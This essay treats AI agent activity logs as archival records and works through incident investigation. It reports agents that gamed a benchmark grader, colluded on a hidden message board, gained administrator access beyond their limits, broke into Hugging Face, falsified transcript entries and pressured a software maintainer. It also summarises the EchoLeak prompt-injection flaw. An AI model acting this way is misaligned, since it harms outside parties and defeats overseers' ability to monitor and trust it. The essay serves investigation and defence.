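# Keeping the activity logs of AI agents as archival records: selection, retention, integrity and custody

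## What is an agent's activity log, and what makes something a record?

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out a task by acting on the world, with little or no human direction at each step. It may search the web, run code, send email or spend money. Most current agents are built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. Ordinary software called the scaffold assembles the model's prompts, runs its tools and returns the results. The scaffold can also store the inputs and outputs as the agent works, and this stored material is the agent's activity log.

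People use such logs mostly after an incident, an event in which an agent's use or malfunction directly or indirectly causes harm. The log may be the only evidence of what information the agent received and what it did. But complete logs take up storage and contain private material, and the companies that hold them often delete them after a fixed time. Archivists, who decide which documents an institution keeps and then look after them, faced similar problems with paper and later with email, and they have terms for describing these problems.

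### One run of a refund agent

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle customer complaints. The shop is the deployer, and the company that made the underlying model is the developer. On 20 March, a customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for a £40 refund.

When the customer's message arrives, the agent already has instructions in its system prompt, a standing text sent to the model at the start of every run. Here the instructions include a rule that a person must approve any refund above £50. The scaffold joins the system prompt to the customer's message and sends both to the model. A full log holds the two texts and the combined version, because the template that joins them can be faulty.

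The model first writes a passage of reasoning, noting that the customer wants a refund and so the order needs checking. This is the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. The model then makes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool (here, the order database) and the data to pass to it (an order number). The scaffold makes the call and returns the result, which lists one £40 kettle delivered on 3 March. A second call fetches the shop's returns page, which allows refunds on damaged goods for thirty days after delivery. After more reasoning, the model calls the payment system to refund £40, receives a confirmation number, and writes the customer a short, polite message.

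Each of these steps produces text, and the scaffold can attach metadata to each piece. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists timestamps, anonymised user and session identifiers, location data, and an identifier for the model or component that produced the entry. The entries, in order from first instruction to last action, form a transcript of the run. The activity log can include much more than the transcript, such as the inputs and outputs of a filter that scans incoming text for hostile instructions, or of a second model that checks the first one's replies. The paper recommends storing these too, so that an investigator can work out which part failed.

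Their example of a customer-support agent shows why the less readable entries matter. The agent normally looks up a customer's order history before it gives advice. Sometimes the database refuses the request because the agent has reached its query limit, and the customer gets generic advice instead. The reason is in the database's error message, so anyone who reads only the conversation sees an agent being unhelpful without explanation.

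Even a full log has gaps. An agent that works through a web browser may leave only snapshots of pages, which may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session. The reasoning trace, the text the model produced on the way to an action, is not always a faithful account of how it got there. The log also identifies the model but does not contain it. To run the refund again, someone would need the exact checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights, the numbers set by training) and a configuration record that identifies that checkpoint and lists the system prompt, scaffold, tools and settings in force.

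### What an archivist means by a record

To a programmer, every line of this log is already a record, since in computing the word can mean any set of related data that software treats as a unit, such as a row in a table. Archivists use the word more narrowly. InterPARES Trust's *record*, an entry in the terminology database of an international research project on digital documents, defines a record as a document that somebody made or received during a practical task, as an instrument or by-product of it, and then set aside to act on or consult later. The call to the payment system was an instrument of the refund because it moved the money, while the reasoning trace looks more like a by-product. Under the international standard quoted in the UN Archives glossary, an organisation or person maintains the information "as evidence and as an asset". A record is therefore information that somebody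 made or received in the course of an activity and keeps as evidence of it.

For the archival scholar Geoffrey Yeo, records are persistent representations of activities, made by participants, observers or the authorised proxies of either. A logging program would seem to count as a proxy. InterPARES Trust quote Yeo's point that the moon's reflection in a pond is a representation but not a record. Heather MacNeil, in *Providing Grounds for Trust* (2000), adds that a record has a fixed form, stable content, an identifiable context and a bond with other records. An isolated log line that reads "refund approved, £40" is poor evidence until somebody can connect it to the complaint and the order.

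No institution can keep everything, so archivists appraise records, deciding which are worth keeping and why. The Society of American Archivists distinguishes this from monetary appraisal, which puts a market price on an item. The National Archives and Records Administration appraises US government records, and under federal regulations each record is classed as either permanent or temporary (eCFR's *What definitions apply to the regulations in Subchapter B?* defines the terms). A retention schedule then fixes in advance how long each class of records is kept and what happens to it afterwards. The shop's schedule might require refund logs to be kept for two years and then deleted. Federal agencies must treat any record without an approved schedule as permanent until it has one, so records left unscheduled by oversight are kept.

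A legal hold is an order or duty that suspends deletion, regardless of the retention schedule, because the material may serve as evidence. If the cracked kettle had scalded the customer and a lawsuit looked likely, the shop would need to put the log under a legal hold. Indiana University Libraries' *Records Management Glossary of Terms* lists "freeze notice" and "preservation order" as other names for it. Marywood University's glossary extends the term to audits and government investigations.

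Custody is possession of records together with responsibility for their safekeeping. One party usually has both when the record is a paper file in a locked cabinet, but they can be split when the record is an agent's log, since the shop answers to the customer for the refund while the log may be stored on the developer's servers.

### Three kinds of trust

When people call a document trustworthy they may have any of three properties in mind, and archivists keep them separate.

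A record has integrity if it is complete and has not been altered since capture. A hotel register with numbered pages, for example, has integrity if no page is missing and nobody has rewritten an entry. The InterPARES researchers consider an electronic record essentially complete and uncorrupted if the message it is meant to convey is unaltered, even if some of the underlying bits have changed.

A record is authentic if it is what it purports to be. The standard example is a will, where the question is whether the person named in it made it on the date it bears. MacNeil divides the assessment into identity (who made the record, and when) and integrity (whether anyone has changed it since), so if a record fails on integrity, its authenticity is also in doubt.

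A record is reliable if it was a true account of the facts when it was made. Luciana Duranti's *Reliability and Authenticity* (1995) gives the example of a certificate of citizenship. If the certificate is reliable, an official can treat it as the fact that its holder is a citizen. For Duranti, reliability depends only on how complete the document's form is and how much control there was over the procedure that created it. Both are fixed when the record is created, so nothing that happens later can make it more reliable.

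A letter that is signed, dated and unaltered is authentic and has integrity, even if the writer lied in it. Duranti made this point about electronic messages when many organisations were adopting digital seals and time stamps. If nobody controlled how a message was written, sealing it proves where it came from but does not make it more reliable. In the refund run, a perfectly kept log would establish that the customer complained of a crack, but not that the crack existed.

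Agent logs do well on one of Duranti's conditions. Users of a record need to know that someone competent, with a duty or direct interest to be accurate, made it within a reasonable time after the event. Ohio State University Libraries' *Trustworthy Electronic Records* allows for records that come from instruments a business routinely uses to conduct the transaction, and a scaffold that writes each entry as the step happens is such an instrument.

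### Why a record stays as it was made

Suppose that a week after the refund, the courier finds a mistake in its data. The kettle arrived on 3 February, not 3 March, so the thirty days had run out before the customer wrote. The shop rightly corrects its order database, and a conscientious employee then changes the agent's log to match.

The log now has the right delivery date for the kettle, but it misrepresents what the agent did. It shows that the agent had the February date and paid out against the shop's own rule, when the agent actually applied the rule correctly to a wrong date. An investigator would look for a fault in the model and miss the one in the courier's data. This is the practical reason for fixity, the principle that a record should not change after it is made, because a corrected record no longer shows what was known or done at the time. The archival remedy is to leave the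 old entry alone and add a new one, with its own date and author, stating that the delivery date was wrong. Later readers can then see both the date the agent used and the correct one.

Hospitals follow this rule for paper charts. LSU Law Center's *Altered Records* advises drawing a single line through a mistaken entry in a patient's chart, keeping the original legible, and writing the new entry beside it with the date and the name and signature of whoever made the change. The reason it gives is that even a trivial alteration throws the validity of the whole chart into question. Electronic charts need the same discipline, and HL7 International's *HL7 Electronic Health Record System Functional Model, Release 2.1.1* has a separate function for managing entries that clinicians amend, correct or add to after completion.

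Unlike a paper chart, which stays the same unless someone writes on it, digital material has to be deliberately fixed, and the first difficulty is deciding when. In the case studies that MacNeil describes, researchers examined working computer systems to find the point at which a record's content is complete and unchangeable. Where a system had no such point, they wanted to know who had the authority to change the content and how the system tracked the changes. For an agent, the natural point is the end of the run. Before then, adding a line to the log does not breach fixity, but editing an earlier line does.

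If the log holds only the web address of a shop's returns page, and not the text that reached the model, the shop alters the evidence whenever it rewrites the page, even if nobody touches the log. Ezell and colleagues address the same problem with the public documentation of agents' tools, and suggest that incident reports link to archived versions of the pages from the time of the incident.

### When a log is not yet a record

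Archival practice does not treat every line of every log as a record, and the US Federal Records Act, which governs the documents of federal agencies, shows why. The U.S. Code's *Definition of records* sets two conditions for recorded information. A federal agency must have made or received it, under federal law or in connection with public business. It must also be "preserved or appropriate for preservation", either as evidence of the government's organisation, decisions, operations and other activities, or because of the informational value of the data in it. The information can take any form. In 2014 Congress replaced a list that began with books, papers and maps with the phrase "recorded information", which expressly covers digital material.

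If the refund agent belonged to a federal agency and returned entrance fees to national park visitors, almost everything in its log would meet the first condition. The second condition requires a judgement about worth. According to eCFR's *Creation and Maintenance of Federal Records*, material is appropriate for preservation if the agency judges that it should be filed for the evidence or information it contains, even if the agency's current filing rules do not cover it. An agency therefore cannot avoid the Act by failing to file material. The authorisation of a payment would almost certainly meet the second condition, but ten thousand automatic checks that the database is online might well not.

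The reasoning trace is hard to classify. The closest category in the regulations is the working file, such as a rough note or preliminary draft. Agencies must keep working files as records if they were circulated to other employees for official purposes and contain unique information that adds to a proper understanding of the agency's decisions. Often nobody reads a reasoning trace at the time, so it would not meet the circulation condition, yet it may be the only account of why the money was paid. In doubtful cases, the regulations require agencies to treat the material as a record.

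Keeping a copy of a log does not by itself make it a record. eCFR's *Electronic Records Management* bars agencies from using backups as their recordkeeping system. Similarly, under the US National Archives' 2026 *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, AI audit trails become records once an agency captures and uses them, for instance in an investigation. By contrast, the National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies* treats AI-generated content that an agency creates or receives as a Commonwealth record from the outset. The agency judges its worth later, when deciding what it may destroy.

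None of these rules binds the online shop or the private company that developed its model, but they are examples of how to decide what to keep as a record. Every holder of agent logs makes that decision, even if only by letting the logs expire, and people in different positions will make it differently. As the archival scholar Victoria Lemieux put it, "one person's 'management information' is another person's 'record'". An engineer who needs last week's logs to fix a bug has little reason to keep what an investigator may want next year.

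The archivists' ideas may not tell us which agent logs to keep, who should hold them and for how long. Archivists developed them for documents written by people, and an investigator could often ask those people what they had meant. A reasoning trace is written by a model, which its developer may have updated, restricted or withdrawn by the time anyone reads the log.

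## What does an incident investigation need preserved?

Suppose the shop's refund agent handles another £40 claim for a broken kettle, and this time the customer receives £4,000. Somebody at the shop has to find out what happened, why, and whether it would happen again. With a complete log, they can fully answer only the first question.

The log shows that the agent looked up the order, calculated a refund of £40 and sent the number 4000 to the payment system, because its instructions told it to give amounts in pence. The payment system paid out £4,000. The rule requiring human approval above £50 did not prevent this, since the agent had calculated the refund as £40. To explain the error, the shop also needs documentation of the system and a history of changes to it, because the payment company had switched the field from pence to pounds the night before and nobody had updated the agent's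 instructions.

The shop corrects the instructions. The agent may now send 40 every time, or it may still send 4000 in one run out of fifty. Records of past runs cannot show which, because the question is about future runs. To find out, somebody has to run the agent a few hundred times against a dummy payment system, so the shop needs a working copy of the same model and scaffold.

### Why the outcome is not enough

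The shop could keep only the outcome, that the agent paid £4,000 to a customer who was owed £40. Most tests of AI agents also record only outcomes. A benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing systems, usually gives an agent a pass or a fail on each task and reports the average. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that such scores mislead because very different runs can end in the same result. A coding agent may fix a bug by understanding it or by copying the finished repair from the project's history. An agent that fails through a small syntax error scores the same as one that fails by deleting a whole branch of the code.

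Their main example, τ-Bench Airline, resembles the refund agent. An agent handles customer service for an airline. It talks to a simulated customer, looks up and changes bookings in a database, and has to follow a policy document. The usual score, pass^5, is the probability that the agent succeeds in all of five independent attempts at a task. If the agent succeeds in c of n attempts, the estimate for that task is C(c, 5) / C(n, 5), where C(n, 5) is the number of ways to choose five attempts out of n. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks. This measure is strict, since an agent that gets a task right nine times in ten will succeed in all five attempts only about 59% of the time.

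Thirteen models averaged 20.8% on the 50 tasks. Kirgis and colleagues then checked the logs, first with language models as judges and then by hand, and found faults in 25 of the tasks. In nine, the expected answer conflicted with the airline's own policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. The models averaged 40.0% on the other 25 tasks, which implies that they scored only about 1.6% on the faulty ones and that faults in the benchmark had been counted as failures by the agents. The search may have favoured this result, because it began with tasks that nearly every agent failed and so was more likely to find faults that lowered scores than faults that raised them. However, another team had already reported many of the same errors.

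The logs also revealed a weakness that the scores did not show. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent to break the airline's policy. Two older models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo, had roughly equal scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper credit, refund or upgrade.

These were test runs, and nobody lost money. But an investigator who knows only that a refund was wrong has no more information than the benchmark's scores provide, and could easily blame the agent for a fault in the database.

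To interpret a log, an investigator also needs to know the conditions of the run. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) list the details that matter: the task, the model's settings (such as temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choice), the scaffold and any limit on its steps, the available tools, and the prompts and error messages that reached the agent. Researchers discovered only later that error messages in AgentHarm, a benchmark that tests whether agents will carry out harmful requests, displayed a file path containing the word "benchmark", which gave away that the run was a test. Hardly anyone would have thought in advance to list file paths among the things to keep, which is a good reason to store the raw text rather than a summary.

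Evaluators' habit of filtering out incomplete runs would be harmful in an incident archive, because a run that crashed, or that somebody stopped halfway, may be the incident itself. Dubois and colleagues filter out such runs before the analysis in their worked example, which makes sense for comparing success rates. Evaluators can safely filter a working copy as long as the original stays complete.

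### Three places to look for a cause

A log may show clearly what an agent did but leave several possible explanations for why. In August 2025, Ezell and colleagues set out a framework for sorting through such explanations. When they wrote it, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI was still in its third draft. Under that draft, companies were to report the chain of events behind a serious incident and analyse its root cause, but the EU had not yet described how to do such an analysis or what information to use. The framework borrows from accident investigation. In aviation, for example, investigators trace a chain of causes from an airline's organisation and supervision, through the conditions of the flight, to the unsafe act.

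For agents, the framework has three categories of cause. System factors are the features of an agent that stay the same from one use to the next: its training data and the feedback it received in training, the training methods, the system prompt and the scaffold. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company said that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have caused the problem in combination. Testing that explanation would require a record of each change.

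Contextual factors are specific to a particular use of the agent, and include the task, the tools and the information available to it. Examples are the switch from pence to pounds, a vague request, a web page behind a paywall, and a tool with more permissions than the job requires.

Cognitive errors are faults in how the agent carries out the task, and Ezell and colleagues divide them into observation, understanding, decision-making and action. They imagine a coding assistant adding card payments to a website. It might overlook code that already exists (observation), or miss that a subscription means billing the customer repeatedly (understanding). It might build its own card form when a safer ready-made one is available (decision-making), or leave out error handling (action). The labels describe visible faults in behaviour, and Ezell and colleagues avoid claiming that agents think as people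 do.

One incident will often involve all three categories, and the boundaries between them can blur. Ezell and colleagues advise putting a factor wherever it best helps to find a remedy. They then match the causes to three kinds of evidence:

| Kind of evidence | Items | Causes the items can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | System prompts; logs of the scaffold's components | System factors |
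| Activity logs | User prompts; external information, such as web pages | Contextual factors |
| Activity logs | Reasoning traces; the model's responses and actions; metadata | All three |
| System documentation and access | Documentation and change logs; system artefacts, such as scaffold code | System factors |
| System documentation and access | Configuration (version, random seeds, temperature); access to the model and system | All three, but mainly useful for reconstructing the incident |
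| Tool information | Each tool's identity and version, functions, instructions, access requirements, stored user data, state and errors | Contextual factors |

For cognitive errors, the table lists only the reasoning traces, the model's responses and actions, the metadata, the configuration and access to the system. Without the log, an investigator can look for these errors only by running the agent again. The table is a poor guide to what a company could safely delete. It does not list user prompts as evidence of cognitive errors, yet an investigator needs the user's request to show that the agent misread it. The table is more useful as a guide to where signs of each cause are likely to appear.

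The paper also distinguishes between what goes into an incident report and what a company keeps in case an investigator asks. The report would include the exact version of the model and system, a basic description of the tools, and the parts of the log that contain nothing sensitive. The company would keep the complete log and a change log for every new version of the model, covering training data, training methods and scaffold code. It would also keep the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it, such as the contents of a shopping cart, and a note of how the agent got access. A password from the user and an account that the agent created for itself would point to quite different problems. (On how long to keep all this, the paper suggests a default period that the company can extend if an investigation follows.)

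Public databases of AI incidents contain almost none of this material, because they rely on news articles and voluntary submissions. Two crashes involving the same self-driving car could look alike in such a database, even if the car braked unexpectedly before one and misidentified a stop sign before the other.

### EchoLeak: a flaw with a one-sentence description

Ezell and colleagues test their framework on EchoLeak, a security flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and other Office programs. Researchers at the start-up Aim Security discovered the flaw in January 2025. Goldman (2025) describes the attack in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*. It began with an innocent-looking email that contained hidden instructions. Copilot scanned the user's emails in the background, followed the instructions, searched internal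 files for sensitive data, and hid where the instructions had come from. The user did not have to click on anything. This is a prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in an agent's input and the agent treats it as an instruction.

Microsoft tried a fix in April and found further problems in May. It had fixed the flaw by 11 June, when Aim published its research, and said that no customers had been affected. If so, EchoLeak was strictly what the OECD calls a hazard, an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The framework also covers hazards.

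The official public description of the flaw is one sentence in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a catalogue of software vulnerabilities. It says that command injection in Copilot lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. The entry has a dash in place of the affected version. Copilot runs only on Microsoft's servers, so customers had no installed copy with a version number, and nobody outside the company could keep an old one. Yet an investigator would want to compare at least the version that Aim attacked, the one after the April fix and the one after the final fix. Microsoft rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rates it at 7.5, because the two disagree about whether the attack reaches beyond the vulnerable component and whether it lets an attacker alter data as well as read it.

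Ezell and colleagues could establish from public information that the malicious email sat in an inbox Copilot could read, and that Copilot's scaffold did not catch the email coming in or the confidential data going out. They could not tell whether the model failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's own requests, or distinguished them and followed them anyway. The right repair depends on which happened, because clearer marking of outside text might help a model that confuses the two but would probably do little for one that follows commands it has already identified as foreign.

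The full prompt, as the scaffold assembled it, would show whether the email was marked as separate from the user's request when it reached the model. Adir Gruss, a cofounder of Aim, told Goldman that the basic design flaw is that agents handle trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process", and an investigator could check this in the assembled prompt. Filter logs would show whether the filters processed the email and passed it, or never received it. A reasoning trace might show that the model had detected something odd about the instructions before following them, but a trace with no sign of this would not prove that it had detected nothing, because traces do not always reflect a model's actual reasoning.

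The change log is the most important record for investigating the repair. It would show what Microsoft changed in April and why that was not enough, and it would help an outsider judge whether the final fix removed the cause or only blocked one form of the attack. Aim's researchers spent about three months reverse-engineering Copilot, and documentation could have spared an investigator at least some of that work.

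Checking Microsoft's statement that customers were unaffected would also require searching the logs of Copilot's activity for every customer, from before January until the final fix, for emails of this kind. Microsoft's public statement did not mention such a search. Three days after the disclosure, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded the flaw's exploitation as "none", which means only that the agency knew of none.

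### What else would the agent have done?

The shop wanted to know whether its agent would repeat a mistake. If an agent has deliberately worked against its instructions, investigators also want to know whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. On 28 July 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities, published a proposal, *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. A propensity is what a model tends to do across many situations, so a log of one situation is limited evidence of it.

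OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A week later, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR proposed that AI companies log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the Hugging Face case a month later.

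Some of METR's questions are about the scope and character of the misbehaviour: which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards active, how the agent's reasoning developed, whether it took steps to deceive people, and whether separate copies of a model colluded. The Decoder gives the access that METR asks for as a single list, but complete transcripts and interviews with staff are fairly clearly the items that serve these questions. Investigating collusion requires more records than the other questions do, because one agent's transcript contains only its own side of an exchange. The developer would need to have kept the logs of every copy that took part, with timestamps accurate enough to put the messages in order.

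METR wants researchers to be able to run all the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, so that they can judge whether the agent would have gone further. They would also need the files, tools and network the agent was working with, because a model that broke out of a test system may behave quite differently in a chat window.

METR's other group of questions concerns root causes. It wants researchers to ask whether particular runs of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks, encouraged the behaviour. They should also ask whether the behaviour emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would address the cause. To investigate, METR wants to run automated classifiers over the training data, for instance to count how often similar incidents happened during training. It would also like ablation tests,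 in which researchers remove part of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. To find out when a sudden change happened, researchers would presumably have to compare checkpoints from different stages of training, so the developer would need to have kept earlier checkpoints as well as the final one.

This goes well beyond the training documentation that Ezell and colleagues ask for. Documentation covers only what the developer noticed and thought worth recording, while a search of the data itself might reveal behaviour that nobody had noticed. It is also much more expensive to provide, because an ablation test on a large model could mean repeating part of its training. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests that narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner. The model and its training data would have to be preserved throughout,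 and even then a rerun may not behave exactly as the original did.

### A minimum list

Few incidents will justify everything METR asks for. To be able to answer all three of the shop's questions, a company should preserve at least the following.

To establish what happened:

- The complete transcript, including reasoning traces, error messages and the full text of every page or file that reached the model. Unfinished runs belong here too.
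- The inputs and outputs of filters, second models and other components, with timestamps and identifiers, so that an investigator can tell which part failed and in what order things happened.
- The state of each tool before and after the run, because the agent's own messages may not show what it changed.

To explain why it happened:

- The configuration record, including which safeguards were active. It takes up very little space, and without it nobody can be sure which version of the system to examine.
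- Change logs for the model, system prompt, scaffold and tools, covering the period before the incident and any later repair.
- Documentation of the training data, feedback and training methods. After a serious incident, the developer should keep the training data as well.

To test whether it would happen again:

- The exact checkpoint and the scaffold code, in a form that somebody can still run.
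- The environment in which the agent worked, or enough of it to build a safe copy, so that investigators can try the old system and the repaired one under the same conditions.

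## What evidence survived in the agent incidents of 2026?

Several times in the summer of 2026, agents under test attacked or misled real organisations. Investigators had only some of the items on the minimum list, and in the largest case some of the transcripts contained false entries.

### How OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether an agent can break into a program through a given flaw. It ran tens of thousands of agents with some safeguards switched off, and meant each one to work alone without internet access. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. Roughly 1,200 agents began leaving one another messages on an internal server that supplied them with software. Agents also reached the internet through this server and found Hugging Face users'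 login credentials there. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how the benchmark would grade them. They got into the company's production systems, private data and source code. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had not intended to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI gives these dates:

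| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent in a training run, blocked from the internet, leaves a file on the software server |
| 12–13 May | Agents begin leaving one another notes there |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the message board; they let the evaluation continue |
| 4–5 July | The server fails under the agents' traffic; staff discover that someone has gained administrator control of it and take it offline |
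| 7–8 July | Testing resumes on a rebuilt server, and agents set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident |
| 19 July | An alert reports unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to Hugging Face's incident |

The starting date is uncertain. The narrative in OpenAI's report begins with the file of 8 May, but the list of events at the end gives agents writing a file to the server on 20 April as the first known instance. Either way, the earliest traces were more than ten weeks old when OpenAI made the link, so a log kept for sixty days would not have covered them.

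OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their incidents by comparing the evidence each had kept. Nobody discovered the attack by reading transcripts. The alert on 19 July concerned unusual use of accounts connected to the software server, and at first nothing tied it to Hugging Face. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face two days earlier, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account with an outside company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while dealing with its own break-in, and its investigators had found the same outside account and the name of OpenAI's server.

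OpenAI says its current system for monitoring reasoning traces would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If so, the traces already contained warning signs, but no person or program was checking them.

### What METR and Redwood Research had

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August, on terms that allowed OpenAI to redact their report. METR lists two main sources. The first was about 1,300 transcripts with the original reasoning traces, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). The second was a bulk copy of the message board, with over 70,000 messages and files. Agents had split the files into pieces to post them, so the researchers had to reassemble them. They identified 5,855 files and decoded 4,489.

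The message board was the weaker source, because the agents could write to it and may have been able to alter existing messages. Agents obtained administrator credentials for the server on 13 July. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI made the dump, they also had administrator rights over the group of machines that ran the server. With those rights they could probably have edited or deleted messages. METR found agents that had tried to do so earlier, but none that had succeeded. It saw little reason for agents to want to tamper with the messages and considered a significant change unlikely. However, it had no transcripts from 19 July, so it could not check the day when tampering would have been easiest.

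METR compared the two sources by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and searching the transcripts for the moment when an agent wrote each one. It found the exact action for 93 of them, and for six more it found an agent that had probably written the message or a program that posted it. This is good evidence that few transcripts were missing, but it doesn't show that the board was complete, since a message that an agent had deleted could not have been in the sample.

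### The first set of transcripts

OpenAI initially gave METR about 80 of the 1,300 transcripts and then about 200 more, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address. This left out most of the attack, even though it is a natural way to select evidence about one. In METR's random sample of messages from the board, 15 concerned the attack, and METR could find the writers of only three of them among the 285 or so transcripts. A more detailed search by OpenAI found six. OpenAI then repeated the test with about 300 messages and concluded that the set of transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

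In mid-August, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had. This time the selection rule required only that the run fell between 7 and 13 July and that the transcript contained the address of the message board. An agent could meet both conditions without mentioning Hugging Face.

With only the first set of records, METR's researchers could not tell how sophisticated the agents' coordination was. They also mistook an agent's name, which kept appearing on the board, for a phase in a large project. The fuller set showed that this agent had taken over the work of the board's founder and sent out hundreds of assignments. It also showed who had written and read most of the messages, which let the researchers trace the attack back to a larger effort to deceive the benchmark's grader.

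They also learned from the fuller set that agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of the transcripts, or over 7%. An earlier automated search for deception had missed this. All the cases METR found were small and obvious tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool an automated grader rather than a human investigator. But the later search also missed at least one case METR knew of, and careful falsifications would have been harder to find.

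In its report, OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see, but METR found false entries in the transcripts that OpenAI had given it. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use a separate log. OpenAI does not say whether they do, and an investigator would need to know before deciding which log to trust.

### What the fuller set lacked

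The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run, but no times for the actions in between. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct those times with the time and computing power available. METR therefore looked for moments when an agent had happened to learn the time, for example by asking its computer for the date. It then estimated the times of the actions between those moments, assuming each step took equally long. The agent had often learned the time through internet access it was not supposed to have.

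METR checked this method in two ways. First, it hid known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. In about 139,000 such trials, half the errors were under roughly 12 seconds and 99.8% were under five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours. The hidden times tended to come in clusters, so this check is weak evidence of accuracy over long stretches without any known time. Second, METR asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. The ten times METR had read directly from transcripts were right to within seconds, and the ten it had estimated were right to within a few minutes. In this incident, 53 agents were posting within three hours of the board's first message, so an error of a few hours could make an agent that copied an idea look like the one that invented it.

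OpenAI was able to look up 20 exact times, which suggests that it had recorded at least some of them outside the transcripts. It would have been far easier to have the scaffold add a time to each entry as it was written than to recover the times afterwards.

Other parts of the transcripts were missing because the agents' containers, the isolated environments they worked in, were sometimes reset to an earlier state. A reset removed the latest part of the transcript and the agent's own memory of it, but left the agent's messages on the board. One agent found messages that it had apparently written but could not remember sending. METR estimated that resets had erased the record of 3–4% of what these agents did after they found the board. Some transcripts also seem to end too early. A program that one agent had started was still posting about three and a half hours after that agent's transcript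 stopped. In all, just under a tenth of the message-board activity was missing from the transcripts.

The transcripts also did not show what ended many of the runs. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators METR had identified in the attack. METR suspected that some outside process had shut them down, but did not know what it was. The logs of whatever system was managing the runs might contain the answer. A transcript normally would not, because an agent cannot record what happens after it stops.

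The transcripts were also too long for three people to read a thousand of them in six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits. One of these agents overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models under investigation. METR saw no sign that it had lied about the transcripts, but was not confident that it would have noticed if the model had. The researchers could not question the other model, a research model that had done most of the damage, because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

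### Stopping the agents without destroying the evidence

After a break-in, responders want to remove everything the intruder touched, but that is where investigators would look for traces. OpenAI faced this conflict twice in July.

On 5 July, it took the compromised server offline, preserved its storage and withdrew the agents' credentials. The next day, it put a new server into service with an empty message board. The old messages should still be in the preserved storage, but METR did not see any from between 26 June and 6 July. It saw one transcript from before the change of server, and had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that nothing critical was missing.

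OpenAI's staff responded more drastically on 20 July. They removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 areas of the server that the agents had used for messages. They also erased the machines known to be compromised, installed clean software on them, and began to rebuild the whole cluster (a group of machines managed as one system), along with a database and the storage.

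OpenAI made the dump of the message board that day, and says that it used a controlled process to preserve the agents' publicly accessible files in the outside account and remove them. It does not say whether anyone copied the disks of the compromised machines before reimaging them. If nobody did, investigators have lost any files or programs that agents left on those disks and no log captured. OpenAI's list of events shows that temporary workloads and disks created by agents had already been deleted on 19 July, 26 minutes before its staff began stopping the runs. The entry does not identify who deleted them.

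There was good reason to act quickly, because on 19 July agents running on a different internal model had regained administrator access using keys and code that earlier agents had left on the server. An investigator would have wanted to keep this material, but leaving it in place was dangerous. The safest course is to cut the machines off from the network, copy their contents to storage that no agent can reach, and only then erase them. OpenAI did roughly this with one server on 5 July. Doing the same with a whole cluster would have been slower, and the agents had by then obtained credentials for several other systems.

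### The UK AI Security Institute's ten runs

Eight days later, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a security challenge on simulated networks. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and had disabled the filters that normally block dangerous requests. In ten of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press one of the project's maintainers to accept it, but a human maintainer refused.

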